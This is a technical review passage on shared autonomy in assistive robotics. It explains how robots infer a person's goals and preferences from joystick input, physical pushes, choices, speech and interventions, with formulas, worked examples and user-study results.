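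The real arm can move at any velocity within a continuous range. Far from the objects, each possible goal pulls the hand towards it with a strength equal to the goal's probability. If two equally likely objects lie ahead, 45 degrees to the left and right, the sideways pulls cancel and the hand moves forward at 71 per cent of full assistance speed. If the hand is directly between them, the pulls cancel completely until the person gives some sign of which one they want. If one object then becomes 80 per cent likely, the net pull towards it is 60 per cent of full strength.

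The robot adds this assistance to the person's command, which keeps its full strength, whereas blending scales the command down. The assistance can still oppose the command, and the person then has to push harder.

### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

In the first test, ten participants with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimization and once with predict-then-act blending. Hindsight optimization was significantly faster and needed less joystick input. But on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average answer was 2.9. With ten people, this preference was not statistically significant, although participants did feel significantly more in control with blending. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Javdani and colleagues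 found in the recordings that people who preferred blending had often been pushing against the robot's help, while some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and gave only small corrections.

The feeding study used a harder task. Each participant chose one of three bites on a plate and lined up a fork above it, using a two-axis joystick with three modes, and the robot then speared the bite. Of 23 able-bodied participants, 22 completed the study, making five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. Blending helped only 31 per cent of the time, starting after 29.4 seconds on average. With hindsight optimization, people finished the alignment in 18.5 seconds.

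The difference arose because the tedious part of the task, rotating the fork to point downwards, came first. This took several mode switches, but all three bites needed the same rotation, so the robot could do it without knowing which bite the person wanted. With hindsight optimization, eight of the 22 participants never switched modes. Participants overall succeeded significantly more often with it than with blending or teleoperation, and they ranked it above blending.

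The 31 per cent depends partly on how the researchers set up the rival method, which measured confidence by the distance to the nearest bite. A larger distance limit would have started the help sooner, but probably with more wrong guesses.

Other results from the feeding study were less favourable. People felt less in control with each step towards autonomy, and on average they ranked teleoperation above both blending and full autonomy, though not significantly. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimization, when the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. The robot's belief about the goal was right in these cases, so more evidence about the goal could not have solved the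 problem.

In the gift-wrapping study, the person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes and a two-armed robot stamped each one, but they could not work on the same box at once. The robot inferred which box the person was heading for so that it could choose another. Javdani and colleagues analysed data from 26 people to compare this robot with one that committed to a single prediction at 50 per cent confidence and one that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

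| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Robot's working time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

A robot that kept updating its belief about the person's goal stayed out of the person's way, and people were idle for 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds with the fixed order. It was also the slowest of the three, partly because the other two used a better motion planner. Participants' ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision, not on the method.

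The three studies give good reason to help early when the possible goals share a difficult first step. They offer less guidance for tasks where the paths to different goals separate immediately, because the robot can do little to help until the person has shown which way to go.

### When the goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals the robot knows. Suppose a person steers towards a bowl that isn't on the robot's list, and that their movements have a probability of 0.001 if they want the tea and 0.00001 if they want the water. Neither goal explains the movements well, but the robot assigns the tea a probability of 99 per cent.

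Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this with a simulated arm. As the arm moved along an ideal path to an unknown goal, the belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1, and a rule that set the robot's share from this belief would have left the person with no control. Their remedy is to ask how well each known goal explains the input in absolute terms. They add a factor β to the noisily rational model, p(ξ | *g*, β) ∝ exp(−β*C*ᵍ(ξ)), and estimate it from the input:

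β = (time steps × dimensions of the action) / (2 × excess cost).

The excess cost is the cost of the person's route so far, plus the cost of the best route from there to the goal, minus the cost of the best route from the start. Zurek and colleagues add a constant to it so that β stays finite when the person steers perfectly. The robot's share of the motion is 1 − 1/β, or zero if β is below 1. Without the constant, an excess cost of 3 after ten steps of a three-dimensional action gives a β of 5 and a robot share of 80 per cent. An excess cost of 30 over the same ten steps gives a β of 0.5, so the person has full control.

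If β is low for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations and learns a cost function for the new task. Eleven people tested this by controlling a simulated arm with a keyboard. On two tasks unknown to the robot, reaching a new goal and pouring from a cup, ordinary blending pulled them towards a wrong goal. With the confidence check, they made smaller errors and used less effort than with blending. They did about as well as with no assistance. After five demonstrations per task, the robot's help reduced the effort of both tasks but didn't make reaching the new goal more accurate.

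This check can lead an assistive robot to withdraw help from someone who especially needs it. A person with a strong tremor who wants the tea also produces a high excess cost, so the robot may conclude that the goal is new. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator could look like someone attempting a new task.

A robot can also build its list during the task. In the system that Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, developed, a camera on the robot's wrist finds the objects on the table, and the centre of each becomes a possible goal. The system scores each goal as

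0.3 × (agreement with the joystick) + 0.7 × e^(−distance),

and the robot's share rises with the best score, up to a limit of 80 per cent. Eighteen people compared this with teleoperation and with the same assistance working from a list that the researchers had supplied.

When the list was correct, the camera did nearly as well as the list. In a second task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and the researchers left it off the list. The list-based robot then performed significantly worse than plain teleoperation, and nobody preferred it. This happened because an object right next to the gripper scores 0.7 for distance alone, and pushing directly away from it only lowers the score to 0.4. The robot kept turning from one listed object to the other, and people reached the target only because the 80 per cent limit left them some control. The problem did not occur with the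 camera, because the target was then on the list.

In a third task, a second person kept putting new bottles on the table for the robot to shelve. The camera-based system was not significantly faster here than the outdated list, though people rated it as more helpful. It still needed to be told where the bottles should go. On its own, it can only find goals that are objects in view, so it would not have discovered Zurek and colleagues' pouring task.

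### Changes of mind and changes of strategy

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays the same throughout, so old evidence counts as much as new evidence. Suppose each left tilt is four times as likely from someone who wants the tea as from someone who wants the water, and each right tilt is equally strong evidence for the water. If the person tilts left ten times and then changes their mind, they must tilt right ten times to cancel the earlier evidence, and the robot begins to favour the water only after that.

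One remedy is to include a small chance that the goal changes in the POMDP's transition function. With a 5 per cent chance of a switch before each tilt, the robot's belief that the person wants the tea levels off at about 98 per cent, and two tilts to the right bring it below 50 per cent. But the robot can then never become quite certain, and one or two clumsy movements can overturn a correct belief.

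Gaze is among the earliest signs of what someone is about to do, so it could reveal a change of mind sooner than most other evidence. In *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021) estimated a person's immediate intention from eye movements during simulated teleoperation. Their models predicted intentions well and worked for new users and new arrangements of objects.

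A further assumption is that people steer as if the robot were not helping. Javdani and colleagues' own grasping study contradicts this. One participant never gave any input along one axis, because the assistance always moved the hand correctly along it. For this person, a stick at rest meant "carry on", but it had no effect on the model's estimate of the goal. Javdani and colleagues point to other researchers' more general models of users who adapt to the robot, but these are too slow to compute for continuous motion.

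### Waiting for evidence or asking for it

A robot using hindsight optimization never asks the person a question. The method assumes that the goal will soon be known anyway, so it gives a question the same value as a pause of the same length. Javdani and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person using a joystick constantly provides information, and that people get frustrated when a machine keeps asking them for answers. A robot that deliberately gathered information might also test the person's reaction by steering the hand away from where they wanted it.

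The defence depends on a steady flow of input. It is weaker when the robot takes over a whole step, such as pouring, because the person stops steering and the robot can act on a wrong guess for a long time. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this situation. While the person drives the robot, a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, lists plausible tasks in the scene. A second model picks one based on recent images and movements. The system makes several such calls in parallel and proposes a task aloud only once enough of the answers agree. The person accepts or rejects the proposal with a key press.

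The language model mainly contributes common sense about which goals are likely before the person's movement is considered. Suppose a person is moving a jar of pasta, and the movement is three times as likely if the goal is the laptop as it is if the goal is the cooking pot. If people pour pasta into pots twenty times as often as onto laptops, the probability that the pot is the goal is still 87 per cent. Javdani and colleagues' formula can include this knowledge in the prior p(*g*), but somebody has to supply the numbers. Liu and colleagues leave the judgement to the model instead of calculating an explicit prior.

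Thirteen able-bodied people used the system for tasks of two to five steps with a mobile robot.

| | Teleoperation | Nearest goal | Bayesian inference | Casper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76.4% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 88.9% |
| Time | 256.0 s | 248.0 s | 253.1 s | 218.5 s |

The version of Bayesian inference that did poorly in this study used only the distance between the gripper and each object, so the result doesn't show how useful joystick input is as evidence. But in a separate test on recorded movements, a version that also used the joystick did about as well on average as the distance-only version. The poor result is therefore more likely due to the method's lack of common sense than to the missing joystick data.

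### Goals in open language

Casper can propose only tasks that combine an object with a skill from its library. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by training a model to describe the person's intent in free-form text. The model outputs both the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and the mission it serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". Both are needed because someone picking up an apple may instead intend to hand it to another person. Once the operator approves the mission, a vision-language-action policy receives it as an instruction and finishes the task. If the operator takes over again, the next inference uses only images from after that moment, so evidence about an earlier goal doesn't affect it.

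Jia and colleagues trained the model on 5,500 recorded robot episodes and scored its descriptions by how close they were in meaning to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.82 for missions, while the best of six other models scored 0.56. Its mission score was 0.72 for actions and missions whose descriptions had not appeared in training.

The model scored 0.78 when given only the opening image of an action and a list of completed steps, and 0.85 by the end of the action. On these recordings, it could infer most of the goal from the scene and the previous steps, and watching the person move added little. Real kitchens may offer more choices at each moment, in which case movement would matter more.

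In five tasks on a real robot arm, with five trials each, operators spent 35 per cent less time steering than when GPT-4o inferred the mission, and 40 per cent less than when GPT-5.6 Luna did. The tasks didn't always finish sooner, because the policy moved the arm more slowly than a skilled operator would.

Jia and colleagues point out that their model gives no reliable measure of its own confidence. Without one, a robot cannot average costs over several possible missions as hindsight optimization does. The newest systems can recognise far more goals than Javdani and colleagues' arm could, but they have gone back to predicting one goal and acting on it, with the person's approval as the safeguard.

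Another way out is to let the person state the goal. In Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, the user gives a spoken instruction and the joystick becomes evidence about the next movement. The policy's own distribution over movements *a* serves as the prior, and the joystick command *u* is a noisy measurement of the movement the person intends:

p(*a* | *u*) ∝ p(*u* | *a*) · p(*a*).

Suppose that, in one dimension, the policy's prior has a mean of 6 centimetres a second and a variance of 4, and the stick input is 10 centimetres a second. If the stick's variance is 1, the best estimate is 9.2, and if it is 16, the estimate is 6.8. For a single bell-shaped prior, this is ordinary blending, with weights that depend on how precise each source is. The robot also requests input when it is about to grasp or release something, because such policies fail most often at those moments.

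A person can say in a second what goal they have in mind, while a robot might need half a minute to infer it from joystick input. Javdani and colleagues argued against relying on speech because people cannot easily describe exactly where to set down a cup or how large a bite to cut. Belsare and colleagues add that language is not a workable way for many disabled people to control a robot.

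## Corrections and preferences as evidence of how the task should be done

A robot that has identified which drink a person wants must still infer how high and how fast the person wants its arm to move, and how far from the laptop it should stay. When the person pushes the arm, the push is evidence about those preferences.

Most robots that people can safely push don't use the push as evidence of how the task should be done. They run impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its planned path, so it gives way when pushed and returns when released. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that such a robot treats the push as a disturbance and doesn't change its plan. They argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. If so, a push at one moment is information about the rest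 of the task, and a robot pushed to carry a cup lower should keep it low after the person lets go.

### From a push to a new path

Losey and colleagues assume that the person judges a path by a few features, such as closeness to the table, and that some features matter more than others:

score of a path = θ · Φ(path) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Φ measures how much of each feature the path contains, and the weights θ are hidden. The problem is again a POMDP, but θ is continuous, and an exact solution would take far too long to compute while someone is pushing the robot. The robot therefore keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full belief. As with hindsight optimization, it never acts just to gather information.

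A push lasts a moment, while the features describe a whole path. So the robot works out which path the person seems to be asking for, by spreading the push along its plan:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹*u*.

Here *u* is the push, μ sets how far it bends the path, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. The start and end stay fixed. In the version Losey and colleagues used, a push that lowers the middle of the path by 10 centimetres also lowers the points a quarter and three-quarters of the way along by 5 centimetres.

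The next step uses the noisily rational model from goal inference. People tend to ask for paths that score better by their own weights, and they avoid pushing harder than they need to. If ΔΦ stands for the features of the intended path minus those of the planned path, then

p(intended path | planned path, θ) ≈ exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ × (distance between the paths)²).

The robot also assumes that the true weights are probably near its current estimate, with a bell-shaped prior of variance α. The effort term does not contain θ, so it drops out, and the most probable weights are those that maximise

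θ · ΔΦ − (distance between θ and old θ)² / 2α.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔΦ − (θ − old θ)/α = 0, or

new θ = old θ + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path).

The robot raises the weight of each feature that the push increased and lowers the weight of each feature that it reduced. It then plans the best path for the new weights from the start of the task, even though part of the task is already over. If it replanned from wherever the person had moved the arm, the arm would never resist, and the person could not feel what the robot was planning to do.

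In a simulation with a laptop in the way, Losey and colleagues found that simply following the intended path took more corrections and more effort than learning weights, because each push changed the path only locally. Weights also carry over to new places within the task. A robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to a second table that nobody has pushed it towards.

### What the person did not mean to change

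Suppose that the robot has two features, closeness to the table and keeping the cup upright. It starts with θ = (0, 1), so it gives no weight to height, and α is 0.1. Its planned path has features (2, 10). The person pushes the arm down, which also tilts the cup slightly, and the intended path has features (6, 9). The update is

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (4, −1) = (0.4, 0.9).

The first number reflects what the person wanted, but the second means the robot now puts less weight on avoiding spills, which the person didn't ask for. One such push does little harm, but five would bring the weights to (2, 0.5).

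This happens often, because it is hard to push a seven-joint arm so that only one feature changes. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, in which the robot assumes each push is meant to correct only one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most, after scaling all features to be equally sensitive, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, closeness changed by 4 and uprightness by 1, so the new weights are (0.4, 1). The person can still correct the tilt with a separate push.

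The second rule can also fail. If a clumsy push lowers the cup a little and tilts it a lot, changing the features by (1, −3), the robot treats the push as a correction to tilt alone. The weights become (0, 0.7), so the robot learns only the mistake. Updating both weights would have given (0.1, 0.7), which at least reflects part of what the person meant.

### Two studies with a robot arm

Losey and colleagues tested both ideas on a JACO2, an arm with seven joints. In the first study, ten people corrected a robot that was carrying a cup at a bad angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. They did each task twice with impedance control and twice with learning. People differ in how they would carry a cup, so the researchers showed everyone the target path and asked them to guide the robot onto it with as little pushing as possible.

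With the learning robot, people pushed for less time and with less force, and the cup stayed closer to the desired path. All three differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated both robots from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| | Robot returns to its old path | Robot learns from the push |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
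| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The simpler robot did as well as the learning robot on the last two rows, where the differences were not significant. It acts like a spring, which is easy to understand. One participant said that after a hard push the learning robot "would seem to fall into another mode" and then did things correctly.

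Each of these tasks had only one wrong weight, so the robot could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. In the second study, it could. Twelve people used both update rules on a robot that weighed three features: path length, distance from the table, and the angle of the cup. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants which rule was active.

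When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time was clearly better, and the final weights for both the table and the cup were closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time better protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the correct height significantly less well than when it updated all the weights at once. Losey and colleagues don't explain this, but it would happen if the pushes changed the angle more than the height.

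In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. But the two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in how successful people felt as teachers. The arm's actual path was also about equally good overall. The main benefit was what the robot had learned by the end, which would matter more over a longer task than in one short delivery.

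### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Both rules assume that the robot's features can represent what the person wants. Suppose the robot has a feature for height but none for the angle of the cup. The person turns the cup upright, which also happens to lower the arm. The robot can interpret the push only as a correction to height, so it changes the height of the whole path. The person then has to correct the height as well, and the cup is still tilted. Keeping a full belief over θ does not help, just as it did not help with goals missing from the robot's list.

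Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the robot check whether any of its features explains the push. The test is efficiency. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the cup dropped only a little, there was a much easier way to get the same drop, so the drop was probably not the point. The robot computes the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and from this a confidence

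β = *k* / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push)),

where effort is the square of the force and *k* is the number of dimensions of the push. With *k* = 7 and λ = 1, a push with an effort of 10 gives a β of 3.5 if the smallest possible effort was 9. If an effort of 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.4. A similar β appeared in the work on unknown goals by Zurek and colleagues, where it measured how well a known goal explained the person's steering.

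To turn β into a probability, the researchers recorded single pushes from twelve people whom they had told what to correct. They therefore knew which pushes a given set of features could explain, and those pushes did have significantly higher values of β. The robot uses these records to estimate *p*, the probability that its features explain a new push, and scales its learning to match:

new θ = old θ + α × *p* × ΔΦ.

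When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary update. When *p* is 0.1, a push that would have added 0.4 to the weight on closeness adds only 0.04.

Another twelve people then corrected a JACO2 arm in four tasks, two of which required a feature that the robot lacked. In those two, the robot with the confidence check came significantly closer to the behaviour the researchers had asked for, and its weights changed less. In the other two, where the robot's features were adequate, the check made no significant difference. Participants agreed that the robot with the check learned fewer things they had not intended. They did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted, which is reasonable because a robot without a feature for tilt still cannot learn to keep the cup upright.

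The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm through a whole delivery while keeping the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no feature to represent. From one starting position, some of the routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot did have a feature for that. It concluded with high confidence that these people wanted to protect the laptop. Adding features makes a missing one harder to detect, because the robot has more wrong explanations that might fit. More varied input helps, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it.

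Even when the robot has a feature, people may understand it differently from how it is defined. The researchers had defined closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, and the best path by that measure drops to the table at once and then slides along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration of this kind scored poorly by that measure, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the right weight.

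### Choices between two paths

A person who doesn't want to touch the robot can watch two paths and choose one. This fits the same model, because a push is already a kind of choice, in which the person rejects the planned path in favour of the intended one. If the noisily rational person has only two options, the probability of choosing A over B is

p(A over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

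In the earlier example, the lower path has features (6, 9) and the higher path has features (2, 10). A person with weights (0.5, 1) scores them 12 and 11, so chooses the lower path 73 per cent of the time. A person with weights (0, 1) scores them 9 and 10 and chooses the lower path 27 per cent of the time. If the robot initially gave each set of weights a probability of 50 per cent, seeing the person choose the lower path would raise the probability of the first set to 73 per cent.

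A choice between two paths carries less information than a push, because it does not show how the person would improve the chosen path. Learning from a choice also requires a weaker assumption, which is only that the person likes the chosen path better than the other, even if neither is good.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, apply this weaker assumption to corrections themselves. The study uses 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised an arm picking up and placing objects, and rewrites each one as a set of pairwise preferences. Some compare the corrected path with the path it replaced. Others use the time before the person stepped in, on the theory that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse in the person's eyes, so that each moment was preferable to the next. The chance of preferring *a* to *b* follows a bell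 curve in place of the formula above, but the idea is the same:

p(*a* over *b*) = *F*((*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)) / σ),

where *V* is the value the robot learns, σ is the noise in people's judgement and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparing the old and corrected paths point by point was the best single method for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. The behaviour before the correction was better for predicting when the correction would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the point-by-point method. Both worked about as well for inferring the goals of people not in the training data.

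Wang and Fitzgerald also compared a weighted sum of features, like the one Losey and colleagues use, with a small neural network. For the point-by-point method, the error in the inferred goal was 1.57 with the weighted sum and 0.07 with the network. This suggests that a weighted sum can miss much of the information in a correction, at least with this study's features, which described qualities of the motion such as its consistency. Nobody has yet used the learned values to steer a robot. The timing test included only runs in which a person stepped in, so it measures how well the method predicts when someone will correct the robot, not whether they will.

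### Corrections that make sense only together

Losey and colleagues treat every push as separate evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a case where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag on the dry side and does not want it squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second learns that squeezing the bag is acceptable.

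Their method scores the whole sequence of *K* pushes for each candidate θ:

*D* = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ × (score of the path after push *t*) − γ × (total effort of all pushes).

In this formula α makes older pushes count for less, and γ sets the cost of effort. The robot then compares *D* with *D*\*, the best value that any sequence of *K* pushes could have achieved under the same θ:

p(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(*D* − *D*\*).

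Comparing *D* with *D*\* keeps the robot from misreading the first push as a sign that the person doesn't care about the bag. If the person does care, even the best possible sequence squeezes the bag for a moment, so the actual pushes come close to the best. With, say, *D* = 8 and *D*\* = 8.5, the likelihood is 0.61. If the person cares only about the destination, the effort spent restoring the bag's shape was wasted and a better sequence existed. With, say, *D* = 9 and *D*\* = 11, the likelihood is 0.14. Finding *D*\* is slow because the robot has to search over when to push as well as how, so it does the search before the task for a set of possible weights and looks up the answers while the person is pushing.

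Nine people each corrected a pair of physical robot arms five times as the arms carried a bag, and the robot had to pick the right set of weights from three candidates. It chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when it considered the corrections as a sequence, 53 per cent when it used only the final path after all the corrections, and 31 per cent when it treated the corrections as independent, which is about what guessing would achieve. The final path was misleading because people could never get both arms right at every point along the way.

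In an online simulation with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when there was only one robot to correct. People can correct a single robot almost perfectly, so the final path shows what they wanted. However, it comes too late to help with the current task.

### Putting different kinds of input together

People rarely stick to one way of teaching. Someone might guide the arm through the whole job once, then push it when it gets a detail wrong, and later say which of two attempts was better. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how earlier methods combine these inputs when the robot already has the right features. Each input multiplies the robot's belief:

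p(θ | all input) ∝ p(demonstrations | θ) × p(corrections | θ) × p(preferences | θ) × p(θ).

Suppose two sets of weights are initially equally likely. A demonstration is three times as probable under the first set as under the second, a push twice as probable, and a choice 2.7 times. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the first set by about 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent, although no single input was convincing alone. The multiplication is valid only if the inputs are independent given θ, and the grocery bag example shows how this condition can fail.

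Mehta and Losey's method does not use fixed features. Instead, a neural network learns to score each state of the robot and the objects around it, and demonstrations, corrections and preferences all train it in the same way. In each case, the person's path should score higher than similar paths the person did not choose. For a demonstration or a correction, the robot generates these alternatives by distorting the person's path. It can also ask the person to rank paths, choosing the ones that would most reduce its uncertainty. In simulations and a user study, this method learned manipulation tasks more accurately than the methods they compared it with, especially when the robot's designers had not expected the task. It deals with a missing feature more completely than learning less from the push does, since the robot can eventually learn what the person wanted. The drawback is that the network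 starts with no information about what matters and has to learn it from the person's input.

### Words and pushes

Speech can resolve much of the ambiguity of a push. If the person says "keep it low" while pushing the arm down, the tilt of the cup is clearly an accident. The push still shows how low, which the words don't specify. Some systems give a spoken correction directly to the robot's policy. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the correction to update θ instead.

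One language model reads the sentence, along with a description of the scene and of what the push changed, and marks the features that the person is talking about. A second one estimates how much each of those weights should change, and how confident it is. For each feature, their update works out to a weighted average:

change in θ = (1 − κ) × *v*ΔΦ + κ × μ, where κ = *v* / (*v* + σ²).

The term *v*ΔΦ is the change that the push alone would cause, and μ is the change inferred from the words. The variance σ² is large when the language model's estimate is uncertain. The factor *v* serves as the learning rate α, with its normal value for features that the person mentioned and a value close to zero for the others.

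In the earlier example, the push alone would add 0.4 to the weight on closeness and take 0.1 from the weight on keeping the cup upright. Suppose that "keep it low" suggests an increase of 0.8 for closeness, and that *v* and σ² are both 0.1. Then κ is 0.5 and the weight rises by 0.6, halfway between the two suggestions. The person did not mention tilt, so *v* is perhaps 0.001 for that feature, and its weight stays at 0.999. With a vaguer phrase, σ² might be 10, and closeness would rise by about 0.4, almost the same as with the push alone. The formula has the same form as policy blending, but it mixes two estimates of a preference instead of two velocities.

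In simulations, adding words to physical corrections made the learned weights much more accurate. On a road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with steering corrections alone, 0.30 when words only selected which features to update, and 0.08 with the full method. Words alone did about as well as words and pushes together, with errors of 0.043 and 0.044 respectively on a simulated robot arm. However, in the words-alone condition the language models still received a description of what the push had changed, and their estimates got worse without it.

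The simulated people always said something that matched one of the robot's features, but real people didn't always do so. When fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, some said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to a preference about cones or puddles. Combining speech and steering still gave significantly lower error than either alone, and participants preferred the combination. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the weighting kept the robot from learning the wrong preference. Another said "coin" for "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because there was a cone in the scene. These are two anecdotes, and Abi Nader and colleagues have not systematically measured how the method handles contradictions.

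People found the combined method easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Recording the speech, transcribing it and running two language models took roughly three to six seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 40 to 80 metres. That delay is acceptable for learning a lasting preference about cones, but the person still has to steer around the first cone.

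### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Some preferences are hard to express by pushing a robot. If a cup stands next to a laptop and the person pulls the arm away from both, the pull does not show which of them mattered. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person change the scene instead of the robot's path. The robot replays the same motion in extended reality, a display that can mix virtual objects with real ones, while the person drags the virtual laptop away until the motion is acceptable. The person moved only the laptop and the path stayed the same, so neither the cup nor the path's length, speed or posture can explain the edit.

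FERRET builds on an earlier method for teaching a robot a missing feature. There, the person records a trace by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak, and a neural network learns a value that falls steadily along the trace. FERRET accepts the same kind of trace from a moving object. It also receives each object's type and condition, so the person can teach the robot that an open cup must not pass over the laptop but a closed one may.

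Ngui and colleagues tested three versions of FERRET and the earlier method in simulation. When the cup was beside the laptop, none could identify from the robot's movements which object to avoid, and all four learned to avoid the area around both. When the laptop moved instead of the robot, one version learned to avoid only the laptop. That version computes each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the hand to the right. The other two versions, which learn the relations between objects, marked too wide an area as forbidden. They did better on the rule about open and closed cups, correctly learning almost no penalty for a closed one.

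The researchers made all of these edits themselves, and they plan a user study to find out when people would choose to move the scene rather than the robot. An edit also takes longer than a push and needs a virtual copy of the room, so it suits teaching before or between tasks better than correcting a robot that is already handing someone a cup.

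## Interventions as training data for later

Retraining a policy on a correction spares the person from repeating it at the next meal and passes the change on to every other robot that runs the same policy, so the case for retraining gets stronger as fleets grow. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots improved one shared VLA policy with data from their own attempts and from people's interventions. The policy averaged a 95 per cent success rate on eight tasks, with the largest gains on the longest ones. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that develops such policies, has a partner called Weave, whose robots fold laundry for paying customers. The company reports that adding Weave's data to the policy's early training halved the number of times remote staff had to step in per load. Neither figure separates the effect of corrections from that of the other data, but both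 improvements outlasted the task in which a robot collected the data.

### Why copying people is not enough

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which people demonstrate a task and the policy learns to reproduce their actions. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains why this tends to produce robots that succeed only some of the time. A small mistake, such as a slightly misplaced gripper, puts the robot in a situation a little unlike its training data. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it further from that data.

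Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first, because nobody demonstrated how. On average, it spends 11 steps off course in a 50-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. If it could recover within one step, those averages would be 0.5 and 1. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) notes that the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs grows with the square of the task's length.

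DAgger (dataset aggregation; Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) collects examples in the situations the robot itself gets into. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert labels every state it visits with the action they would have taken. The policy then trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the robot tends to tip a cup, the expert's labels soon include the wrist movement that levels it. The number of labels grows only in proportion to the task's length.

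DAgger is hard on the expert, who has to label every state, including many that a competent robot would never reach. The expert also has no real control while the robot is moving. Spencer and colleagues point out that people who cannot feel the effect of their steering respond late and then over-correct.

In human-gated versions, the person decides when to take over. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a supervisor watches the robot, takes control, brings it back to safety and returns control. Only the stretches under human control go into the training set. This takes much less work, and the robot responds normally to the person's actions. But nearly all the new examples are rescues, so the policy learns to recover from unsafe situations rather than avoid them.

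### Learning from when people take over

Spencer and colleagues argued that HG-DAgger discards useful data. When a supervisor grabs the wheel, we can infer that the car was already in a bad state, and when the supervisor leaves it alone, that its driving was good enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a cost *Q* for each action in each state, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. A recorded run supplies three kinds of constraint on *Q*, where *B* is a fixed threshold.

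| Part of the run | Meaning | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in control, well before a takeover | Good enough | *Q* ≤ *B* | max(0, *Q* − *B*) |
| Robot in control, just before a takeover | Bad | *Q* > *B* | max(0, *B* − *Q*) |
| Person in control | Copy this action | *Q* of the person's action is below *Q* of every other action | Sum of max(0, *Q* of the person's action − *Q* of the other action) |

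With *B* at 0, an action that the person tolerated adds a penalty of 0.4 if its cost is 0.4, and no penalty if its cost is below zero. The method therefore does not learn which tolerable action is best. This reduces the data needed, because learning the best action everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere.

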